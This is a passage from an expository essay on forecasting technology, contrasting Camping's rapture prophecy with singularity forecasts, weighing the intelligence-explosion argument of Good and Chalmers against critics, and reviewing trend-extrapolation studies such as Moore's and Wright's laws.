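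Kurzweil explains why this can work by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics let us predict the behaviour of the gas very well. The comparison suits a quantity that depends on small contributions from thousands of engineers, because one team's failure hardly matters. It is much less convincing when everything depends on a single breakthrough. If superhuman AI needs one idea that nobody has had, there is no large set of similar ideas to average over, and Popper's argument mostly applies again. A forecaster who relies on a trend is therefore assuming that ordinary progress will be enough.

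Forecasts of technology are further complicated because people act on them. Moore himself came to see his law as something that almost drove the industry instead of just recording its progress. Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. This influence may help a forecast come true, as in Moore's case, or keep it from coming true, as in Marx's.

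### What a known cause adds

Popper's thread and the doctor's diagnosis involve a known law or cause, but a forecaster can also predict from a recurring pattern alone. Babylonian astronomers recorded eclipses of the Moon for centuries, and by the sixth century BC at the latest they had noticed that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days, a period now called the saros. This let them work out in advance when an eclipse was possible, though they regarded eclipses as signs from the gods, and their surviving tablets contain arithmetic but no account of the Earth's shadow.

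The cycle does have a cause. The Moon's orbit is tilted about five degrees from the plane of the Earth's orbit, so a lunar eclipse can happen only when the Moon is full and near one of the two points where its orbit crosses that plane. After 223 lunar months, the Moon is again full and near the same crossing point, having returned there 242 times.

But 242 returns take about 52 minutes longer than 223 lunar months. Each eclipse in a series therefore happens about half a degree further along than the last, and after some twelve to fifteen centuries the full moon misses the shadow and the series ends. Someone who knows the cause can calculate when the series will end, but a few centuries of records without a theory would give little reason to expect it.

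Knowing a cause also justifies forecasts that go beyond anything on record. The tides are pushing the Moon away from the Earth by nearly four centimetres a year, so in roughly 600 million years it will look too small to cover the Sun even at its closest, and total solar eclipses will end. Nobody could predict this from a list of past eclipses alone, because the Moon's average distance has hardly changed in recorded history.

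A forecaster doesn't need to know what causes a pattern if she has good evidence that it is stable and does not extrapolate far beyond the observed range. Whether trends in technology are stable enough is a statistical question. The singularity is harder to forecast than next year's chips because machines more intelligent than any person are, by definition, outside the observed range. Even if the price of computing followed a smooth curve to 2045, we would still need a reason to think that computing at that price produces such machines.

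### A precise date with bad grounds

Newspapers were mocking the preacher Harold Camping when Smith compared the rapture with the singularity. Camping, a civil engineer by training, ran Family Radio, a Christian broadcasting network. He predicted that the rapture would come on 21 May 2011, at about six in the evening in each time zone, with earthquakes larger than the one that had just struck Japan, and that the world would end on 21 October. Some of his supporters expected the rapture to take about 200 million people, or 3 per cent of humanity.

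A good forecast needs more than precision and falsifiability, because Camping's had both. It named the hour, and it was falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. On 22 May anyone could see that it was wrong.

But Camping derived the date from biblical chronology and number symbolism. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC. In Genesis God gives seven days' warning of the flood, and a New Testament verse compares a day to a thousand years, so Camping counted 7,000 years forward to 2011. To confirm the day, he took the number 5 to stand for atonement, 10 for completeness and 17 for heaven, multiplied them and squared the result. This gave 722,500, which by his count is the number of days from the crucifixion, on 1 April AD 33, to 21 May 2011.

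Camping's arithmetic is correct, but his method can produce almost any date. Multiplying the 144,000 servants of God in the Book of Revelation by 5, Camping's number for atonement, gives 720,000 days, which on his calendar puts Judgment Day on 16 July 2004. The method has no rule for which numbers to multiply or when to square them, so the fact that it can produce a date in 2011 is not evidence for that date.

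Popper (1957) gave astrology as an example of a pseudo-empirical method, which appeals to observation but doesn't meet scientific standards. He wrote that astrologers had a "stupendous mass" of evidence in horoscopes and biographies. Camping similarly had many pages of figures.

The failed date didn't change Camping's grounds for his prediction. He had already predicted that the end would come in September 1994, and when it didn't, he said he had made a mathematical error. Two days after his 2011 date, he announced that an invisible, spiritual judgment had taken place and that the physical rapture would come in October. McDonough describes Marxists responding similarly when the revolution broke out in backward Russia instead of an advanced capitalist country. Some of them said that Lenin's genius had sped up history, although their theory was supposed to give individuals no such role.

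To his credit, Camping stopped setting dates. In March 2012 he wrote to his listeners that he had been mistaken and that trying to predict a date was sinful. But he had given no hint beforehand of what would change his mind.

On the day Camping had predicted for the rapture, Hans Elde, a student about to start university, compared him with Kurzweil in Singularity Weblog's *Irrational Certainty* (2011). Elde shared Kurzweil's hopes for technology but objected to his tone, because Kurzweil said what would happen and when without any disclaimer. The complaint is justified, but the two men are not in the same position. Kurzweil could correct his tone by adding a probability to each forecast, whereas giving the rapture a 60 per cent chance would not have improved Camping's grounds for his date.

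### Five questions

The cases of the doctor, the Babylonians and Camping suggest a working test for any forecast, in five questions.

1. *Is the outcome defined?* Understanding Society (2009), a blog on the philosophy of social science, gives some examples of social predictions. One was that the governor of Illinois would leave office within six months, which is easy to check. Another was that Germany would be the world leader in solar energy research by 2020, and here people could argue for years about what counts as leading.
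2. *Is there a date or a probability?* Without a date, supporters can postpone the event for ever, as Platt complained to Vinge. Without a probability, we can't tell a firm forecast from a hunch. The best forecasts have both.
3. *Are the conditions stated?* The forecaster should say what has to remain true, or happen first, for the outcome to follow.
4. *Could evidence weaken the grounds?* This should be possible before the date arrives. A doctor can repeat a test, and an astronomer can check whether last year's eclipses came on time.
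5. *Is there a rule for revision?* The forecaster should say in advance which observations would change the forecast, and roughly by how much.

Camping passes the first two questions and fails the other three, so those three are mainly what separate a prediction from a prophecy. Knowing the cause makes the third and fourth questions far easier to answer, but the list doesn't require it because the Babylonians would then fail. The answers are also matters of degree. Most forecasts by serious people fall somewhere between exemplary science and prophecy, so the test is more useful for finding what a forecast lacks than for classifying it as one or the other.

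### Scoring a forecast

When a forecaster gives probabilities, we can grade the forecasts. The usual method is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Each event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference between those values and the probabilities the forecaster gave, so lower is better.

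Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. If he meant a 90 per cent chance that it would come between those years, he scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it does and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. If he meant 70 per cent, the scores are 0.09 and 0.49, so the penalty for a miss is much smaller. Because he wrote "surprised" instead of giving a number, nobody can say which penalty he risked. Camping, who was certain, scored (1 − 0)² = 1, the worst possible score, while someone who answers "50 per cent" to everything scores 0.25 each time.

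The score squares the error so that forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who says 70 per cent will score 0.21 on average. Exaggerating to 100 per cent worsens her average score to 0.30, and hedging at 50 per cent worsens it to 0.25.

The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy, not the reasons behind it, so a man who was certain because of a dream and happened to be right would get a perfect 0. Over a hundred such forecasts, he would get some wrong and his score would worsen. But people who forecast a singularity usually make one large forecast and then wait for decades, which gives us almost nothing to average. They could also forecast smaller steps along the way to give us more to score.

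### The test applied

The table sets Camping's forecast beside three forecasts about superhuman or human-like machines. It grades them as their authors stated them, whatever happened afterwards.

| Question | Camping, 21 May 2011 | Good, 1965 | Vinge, 1993 | Kurzweil, for 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the outcome defined? | Yes: believers rise to heaven amid earthquakes | Partly: a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity | Partly: minds of greater than human intelligence, by any of four routes | Yes for the conversation test, less so for other versions |
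| Is there a date or probability? | Exact day, with certainty | More probable than not by the end of the century | 2005 to 2030; "surprised" otherwise | By 2029, no probability |
| Are the conditions stated? | No | Yes for the explosion, hardly for the first machine | Yes: hardware keeps improving, and machines can have minds | Partly: computing gets cheaper, and brain research keeps pace |
| Could evidence weaken the grounds? | No: he held that the Bible is always absolutely true | Yes: research on artificial neural circuitry could stall | Yes: hardware could level off | Yes: either trend could slow |
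| Is there a rule for revision? | No | No | Partly: he described the signs of being wrong, but not how far to move the date | No |

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has at least two versions. In one, a machine passes for human in conversation by that year. He bet on this in 2002 against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, and their written terms require three human judges to hold long interviews with the machine and with human competitors. In the version Big Think reports, projects to reverse-engineer the brain will produce a full synthetic model of it by the same year. A machine might talk like a person without being a model of anyone's brain, so one forecast could succeed and the other fail, and a fair grader has to choose between them before looking at the result.

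Vinge does best on the three questions that Camping fails. From the early 2000s, readers could compare hardware progress with Vinge's description of a world without a singularity and adjust their confidence in his forecast. Camping's listeners had no such way to check his claim until the evening of 21 May. But a forecast can answer all five questions reasonably well and still be wrong, and Vinge's assumption that enough hardware would lead to superhuman minds needs a separate argument.

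Good's entry under conditions is divided because he made two claims. The first, his date for the first ultraintelligent machine, was a guess based on little more than his hopes for neural circuitry. The second has no date and is conditional in the way Popper wanted: if people build such a machine, an intelligence explosion follows. The guess about the century could be completely wrong without affecting the second claim, which depends on whether a machine that is better than people at designing machines would start a runaway process.

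## Does the intelligence explosion argument name a cause?

Good's second claim, that an intelligence explosion follows if people build an ultraintelligent machine, takes up only a few sentences of his 1965 paper. In steps, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
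4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make.

Few people would deny that a machine better than us at everything would be better at designing machines. The dispute is over whether an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose people build the most intelligent machine they can. If it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine more intelligent than any they could have designed, including itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on. Good therefore does name a cause for every machine after the first, which is that the previous machine designed it.

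But he doesn't explain how people will produce the first machine or how much better each machine will be than its designer. These omissions give the strongest support to critics who say the argument lacks a cause. They can accept that machines will design better machines and still deny that an explosion follows.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described the first of these gaps in general terms in "If and Then" (2007), an essay on the ethics of nanotechnology. He complained that writers on future technology open with an "if" that they hardly defend and go on to a "then" so urgent that readers forget the "if". By the end of the sentence, a mere possibility has become something society must prepare for. Good's remark about the last invention is easy to read this way, because he mentions the first ultraintelligent machine as though its arrival were settled.

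One answer to Nordmann is that an unlikely event can still deserve attention if its consequences would be large enough. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it. This is a reasonable argument for studying the singularity, but it gives no reason to think the chance is higher than 1 per cent.

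### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. What he calls AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

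1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be superintelligence soon after.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He did not base his dates on hardware trends, because he thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

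Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and criticized it in a piece on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He complained that the qualification meant "absent anything that may get in the way", and objected that Chalmers would not define his levels of intelligence.

The written version meets most of this. It defines the three levels by comparison with people and mice but leaves intelligence itself undefined. In the paper, a defeater is something that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would count, and so would government bans on the research. The discovery that machines can't become much more intelligent than people would not count, because then the capacity never existed. Chalmers chose this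 definition because, as he noted, defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion was most likely to be prevented by a lack of motivation. People might not want to build such machines, or the machines might not want to build their successors. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent the research, since a foreign power might then get there first. Pinker's example of domed cities, which were never built, shows why motivation matters. Chalmers argues that the capacity will exist, but whether anyone uses it depends on governments, companies and money, which his argument does not cover.

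### The first machine

Chalmers offers two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

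Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Intelligence may have evolved on only a tiny fraction of suitable planets, but anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on one of them. Our existence is therefore weak evidence that evolving intelligence is easy. Chalmers partly conceded this in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his paper. So he gave the argument from evolution a secondary role and relied mainly on the argument from simulating the brain.

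He allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual brain cells and their connections, another century for whatever else inside the brain matters to intelligence, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" are not science. They are cautious, though, and someone who thinks the brain is a physical system but doubts the timeline has to explain why three centuries would not be enough.

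Even if both arguments succeed, they show only that people can build human-level AI, not how they will do it. Chalmers acknowledges this and lists brain simulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and programming by hand as possible routes. He also admits that every route had proved surprisingly difficult and that AI researchers had repeatedly been too optimistic. His first premise therefore gives useful reasons to think that some cause of the kind Good left out exists, but it does not describe steps that an engineer could inspect.

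The argument may not need a human-level machine. Chalmers notes that a much less intelligent system could start the process if it were good at improving itself or at designing improved successors. In 2010, he knew of no clear example. If such systems are possible, forecasters should watch for an explosion starting with machines that are good at AI research, whatever their other abilities.

### Extendible methods

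Chalmers relies on an *extendible method* to get from human-level AI to AI+. This is a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. If somebody creates human-level AI by machine learning, for example, better learning algorithms and more training should soon yield something more intelligent.

Improving a method of creating human-level intelligence does not always produce greater intelligence. The standard method is to have a baby, and as Chalmers observes, better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has the same limitation, since making a simulation more accurate brings it closer to the original brain without making it more intelligent than that brain.

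This leaves a gap between his first two premises. His main argument for human-level AI relies on brain simulation, which he says does not itself lead to AI+. He replies that simulated brains would help people find an extendible method, because we could run them faster, have many work together, or alter them and observe the results. That is plausible, but it adds a step that someone would have to carry out.

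The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, doubted that even machine learning is as extendible as Chalmers assumed. A program that learns to recognise speech gets better at that task but not at designing learning programs, and in 2016 researchers still had to work hard for every improvement to the learning algorithms. People can also learn to do a particular task better much more easily than they can learn to learn better, and average IQ scores rose only slowly over the twentieth century.

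Walsh is right that doing a task well and improving oneself are separate abilities. But his evidence was about machines not built for AI research. Good's argument concerns a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing learning algorithms. Walsh's objection therefore works best against the expectation that improvement will come by itself once machines are generally clever. It also depends on the state of AI in a given year, so new systems could weaken it.

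In *Theorem (informal statement)*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012) went further and claimed that no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense exist unless P = NP. P = NP is the unproved conjecture that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution to a problem, it can also quickly find one. Most computer scientists believe it is false, so if McDermott is right, extendible methods probably don't exist.

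Luke Muehlhauser (2012), who had written a chapter on the intelligence explosion with Anna Salamon, agreed with McDermott about P and NP but thought it didn't matter here, because an explosion only requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people. That is a much lower standard than solving every hard problem quickly, which people can't do even though they outperform chimpanzees. McDermott also complained that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers similarly replied that a small extension is enough to get from human-level AI to AI+. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to find new methods instead of extending the old one.

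### How large is each gain?

The last premise, from AI+ to superintelligence, is Good's loop. Chalmers calls the first machine of greater than human intelligence AI₁, its creator AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them δ (delta). AI₁ then creates AI₂, which is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ. AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on. If this continues long enough, some machine in the series is superintelligent.

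For the series to continue, an increase in intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the *proportionality thesis* and regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. If it holds, a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design one that is 10 per cent more intelligent again. He also describes how it might fail, with a 10 per cent gain leading to a gain of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

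The next table compares the two cases for a machine whose capability starts at 1.

| Steps | Capability if every gain is 10% | Capability if gains start at 10% and halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.210 | 1.155 |
| 5 | 1.611 | 1.206 |
| 10 | 2.594 | 1.213 |
| 50 | 117.391 | 1.214 |
| Without end | No limit | 1.214 |

Capability reaches about 117 times its starting value after 50 steps with steady gains, but with halving gains it never passes about 1.21 times the start, a level the steady loop reaches in two steps. In both cases every machine designs a better one, as Good described, so his loop can run forever without causing an explosion.

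McDermott argued against Chalmers that the intelligence explosion argument is unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition under which every machine in the series is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ, so the increases can't shrink towards nothing.

Chalmers is right that a minimum step rules out convergence, but his argument assumes that step. A critic can ask why AI₂ should be able to create anything that much more intelligent than itself, and the only available answer is the proportionality thesis. Chalmers accepted that this was the key issue and said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on it.

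Walsh makes the same point with a different sum. He writes that if each generation improves by half as much as the last, the system will never more than double its intelligence. That is correct if the first gain is half the starting level, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1. The ceiling depends on both the size of the first gain and how fast the gains shrink.

Halving is a steep decline, however, and milder declines have very different results. We can use *loop strength* to mean the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement causes. It is 1 in the steady case, because each gain leads to another of equal size, and 0.5 in the halving case. The first gain in each row below is 10 per cent.

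| Loop strength | First three gains | Highest capability the loop can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.21 times the start |
| 0.9 | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | 2.65 times |
| 0.98 | 10%, 9.8%, 9.6% | 132 times |
| 0.99 | 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% | About 17,300 times |
| 1 | 10%, 10%, 10% | No limit |

Chalmers suggests that a machine 100 times as intelligent as a person might count as superintelligent. Steady gains of 10 per cent reach that level in 49 steps. With a loop strength of 0.98, where each percentage gain is 98 per cent of the previous one, it takes 144 steps. So neither the loop nor diminishing returns alone can settle whether the argument is right. Critics and defenders both need to show whether returns diminish quickly enough to stop the process before it reaches that level.

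Neither table includes time. Fifty steps could take half a century at a year each, or seven weeks at a day each. Chalmers separates an intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In a speed explosion, machines design faster processors, so each round of design takes less time than the last. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, speed grows hyperbolically and all the rounds fit into four years, ignoring physical limits. With halving gains, the machines at the end of those four years would be enormously fast but only 21 per cent more capable at each thought. They might still transform the world, but Good was describing an explosion in intelligence rather than speed.

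### The evidence for proportional gains

Chalmers defends the thesis briefly. He suggests that a 10 per cent improvement in the abilities that matter would lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, so the next gain should be well above 10 per cent. As a historical example, he says that Alan Turing's ability to design systems differed only a little from an average person's, yet Turing helped to produce the computer while the average person produced nothing of importance.

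In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad finds two faults in this. Turing is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries remained, so his success is a poor guide to the fortieth or fiftieth round of improvement. Using him as an example also confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him, but hardly any could have done his work. It is also not clear that the gap in design ability was small, since the best evidence of its size is what Turing designed.

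Both objections succeed. Chalmers's example makes it believable that the thesis sometimes holds, but the argument works only if it holds dozens of times in a row.

A schoolteacher's analogy shows what the intelligence explosion argument is missing. After Chalmers discussed the singularity at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested applying the same reasoning to teaching. A superteacher would be someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion".

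Nobody expects a teaching explosion, although the argument for one has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests two reasons why the teaching argument fails. We may not be able to produce a superteacher by simply extending how we train teachers now, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, because the capacity of the human brain limits what they can learn. He thinks designing AI may differ from teaching in these respects, and it may well, since a designer can change the machine while a teacher has to work with the brains pupils already have. But that difference is a fact about machines and brains, and it can't be derived from the form of the argument.

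Thorstad argues that the gains will shrink. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A better angler would still face a dwindling supply, so he expects AI researchers to face the same decline as human ones. He adds that one slow component can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process is only ten times faster. Shortages of energy and money, and eventually the laws of physics, impose further limits.

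Advocates accept some of this. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, and nobody in the debate expects infinite intelligence. The two sides disagree about when the slowdown comes. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest intelligence possible, which suggests there is plenty of room above us. Thorstad replies that even a modest decline in returns becomes very large when compounded over many rounds. The difference between a loop strength of 0.98 and one of 0.9 supports him, but neither man estimates which figure is closer to the truth.

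Thorstad therefore relies partly on the burden of proof. The sustained growth an explosion requires would be extraordinary, he says, so it needs extraordinary evidence, and advocates have offered only suggestive considerations. He makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where the fastest growth depends on an assumption that machines become easier to improve as they become more intelligent. The objection is fair against anyone who says an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but weaker against someone who gives it a probability of, say, 10 per cent and looks for ways to test it.

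### What would be exploding?

Thorstad's remaining argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil.

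The chess result is less damaging than it looks, because it depends on how we measure skill. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. A rating that rises in a straight line therefore means odds that grow exponentially. Walsh himself points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But advocates can't save the argument by picking the scale with the steepest curve, because Good's argument depends on improvement in the ability to design better AI, and a high chess rating on any scale is little evidence of that.

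In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter shows how much depends on the choice of measure. Hutter, a computer scientist, largely agrees with Chalmers but thinks Chalmers avoided saying what intelligence is. Hutter has helped to define it mathematically as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score, between 0 and 1, is its average performance across all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI, but better machines could get closer and closer to it.

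On this scale, steady 10 per cent gains can't last. A machine that scores 0.5 can improve by 10 per cent seven times, but an eighth gain would take it above the maximum. Intelligence would then have a ceiling even if its designers never ran short of ideas or resources.

Hutter uses games to explain why. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player never loses, and more intelligence could not improve on that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but computing it is infeasible, so players can only approach it. Suppose a chess program has intelligence *I* on a scale from 0 to 1, and someone reports 1/(1 − *I*) instead. When the program improves from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, the reported score rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and it approaches infinity as the program nears perfection. The new scale has a mathematical singularity, although the program's play has barely changed. Hutter therefore considers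 the original scale more sensible.

He does not conclude that an explosion is impossible. He thinks people probably score so low that machines could leave us far behind without getting near the maximum, though he can't rule out that we are already close to it. Small differences near the maximum could also matter a great deal, as in a sprint won by a hundredth of a second.

Hutter also doubts that more speed means more intelligence. If somebody speeds up a simulated world and everyone in it, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see activity too fast to follow, which may eventually look like random noise. In this scenario computing power has exploded, but neither group has observed an explosion of intelligence. Walsh adapts a remark of Vinge's to argue more simply that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

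Chalmers had tried to avoid these problems by restating the argument without the concept of intelligence. He says he needs only an ability that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with more still, and a link between that ability and others we care about. Programming might be such an ability. If programmers write programs that program better than they do, and those programs do the same, programming ability will explode, and so will anything that depends on it closely enough.

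This version is clearer, because people can measure how well a machine programs without first agreeing on what intelligence is. It also shows another way the forecast could fail, since an explosion in programming ability might do little for the ability to settle a war or run a hospital. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities are correlated to make the explosion interesting, but he calls the extent of the correlation an open question.

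### Returns on reinvested thought

In 1996 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that greater intelligence speeds up the work of raising intelligence, and concluded that there would be a singularity. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he presented the strength of that effect as the open problem to settle and asked what evidence bears on it.

Yudkowsky called the key issue *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. A company can reinvest what it earns on its investments, and whether it grows rich or goes broke depends on the rate of return. An AI system could similarly use its abilities to acquire faster computers or better algorithms, which would increase those abilities and give it more to reinvest. He agreed with Sandberg that several people had written formulas for sudden accelerations in economic or technological growth, but that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally.

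He proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curve, showing how much more ability a given investment of thought produces, and say which assumptions it believes past observations have falsified. His evidence included the history of chess programs. Sceptics who expect returns to collapse would then have to say how quickly, and advocates who expect them to hold up would have to name evidence that could prove them wrong.

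The claim that machines will design better machines stays true under almost any set of results, since even a gain of a hundredth of a per cent makes a machine better. Good's argument becomes testable if it includes the claim that the loop strength is at least 0.98 over the next hundred rounds, because measurements could contradict that claim before anybody builds a superintelligence. Popper asked forecasters for this kind of commitment.

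The measurements would have to be precise. If the first gain is 10 per cent, a loop with a strength of 0.98 raises capability 1.58-fold in five steps, and one with a strength of 0.99 raises it 1.60-fold. An observer who watched only those five steps could easily mistake one loop for the other, even though the first eventually levels off at 132 times the starting capability and the second at about 17,300 times.

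## Can technology be forecast from a trend without knowing its cause?

Forecasters who have no estimate of loop strength can still use trend extrapolation, which means continuing the past pattern of a quantity, such as the price of computing, without modelling its cause. Kurzweil used it to predict a singularity in 2045. Researchers have tested the method on dozens of technologies, and it works well up to about twenty years ahead for those that were already improving.

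### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as a claim about the number of components on a chip. Researchers now use the name more generally for the rule that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Something that costs $100 and gets 10 per cent cheaper every year will cost $81 after two years and about $35 after ten. Under this rule, cost depends only on time, not on how much people produce or how hard they work on improvements.

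Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published an older rule in 1936 after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. Each time the total number ever made doubles, the cost of making one more falls by the same percentage. If that percentage is 20, a product that costs $100 when the total is 1,000 will cost $80 at 2,000 and $64 at 4,000. Cost is proportional to *x*^(−*w*), where *x* is the total made so far, and a fall of 20 per cent per doubling corresponds to a *w* of about 0.32. Ford's Model T followed the rule quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). But Wright considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out. Researchers who apply his law to computers, whose design keeps changing, go well beyond his evidence.

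*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) says that, in Wright's law, production does not directly make things cheaper but tends to rise along with things that do, such as research, and is easier to measure. Economists often describe the law as "learning by doing", which makes production sound like the cause.

The two laws usually give the same forecast. In 1979 Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, pointed out that they match when total production grows at a constant rate. Suppose the total number of solar panels doubles every three years and each doubling makes them 20 per cent cheaper. Their cost then falls by about 7 per cent a year, the steady decline that Moore's law predicts. The forecasts differ only if the growth rate changes. If the total began to double every eighteen months, costs would fall by about 14 per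 cent a year under Wright's law and still by 7 per cent under Moore's.

### Tests on past data

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six rules of this kind on 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and beer. The yearly cost and production data covered 10 to 39 years for each technology. The paper used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data available by some past year, forecasting the years that follow, and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

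Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as good. A rule that combined time with production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. It had enough adjustable numbers to fit random variation in the data that did not recur. The choice among the remaining rules mattered little, because errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

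The near tie between Moore's and Wright's laws confirmed Sahal's explanation, since production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that when one law forecasts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount. Forecasters therefore don't need to know which law is right. But the laws imply different results if a government doubles production or stops it, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

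### A forecast with error bars

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) estimates how wrong a forecast of this kind is likely to be. Its simplest model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose typical size is σ. The shocks are permanent, so one that raises the cost this year also raises it in every later year.

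A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last *m* yearly changes, and then extends it τ years ahead. She can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will accumulate over the τ years, which adds σ²τ to the variance of her forecast (the average squared error). Her estimate of the drift is also slightly off, with a variance of σ²/*m*, and this error grows with every year she looks ahead, which adds σ²τ²/*m*. Together:

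variance = σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

Suppose costs have been falling by 0.10 a year on the logarithmic scale, or roughly 10 per cent, σ is 0.15, and the forecaster has 20 years of data. For a forecast 10 years ahead, the bracket is 10 + 100/20 = 15. Multiplying its square root, 3.87, by 0.15 gives a typical error of 0.58 on the logarithmic scale. The middle forecast is e^(−1), or 0.37 of today's cost, and the one-sigma range, which should contain the true cost about two times in three, runs from e^(−1.58) to e^(−0.42). The last column of the table allows for good and bad years that come in runs.

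| Years ahead | Middle forecast (today's cost = 1) | One-sigma range | Range if shocks come in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.21 to 0.66 | 0.17 to 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.04 to 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.014 to 0.18 | 0.009 to 0.29 |

After 30 years, the top of the simple range is about 13 times the bottom, but even the top is less than a fifth of today's cost. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the drift, which contributes 45 of the 75 units in the bracket. The drift estimate is the larger source of uncertainty whenever a forecast covers more years than the data.

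Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, deliberately basing each on only the last five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon almost exactly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple version of the model predicts. Allowing for shocks that are correlated from one year to the next removed the discrepancy. At the longest horizons, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

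Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. This forecast has a defined outcome, a date and a probability, and each new year of data changes it by a calculable amount. It meets most of the test that separates predictions from prophecies, and they produced it without any information about how the panels are made.

### Solar power against the detailed models

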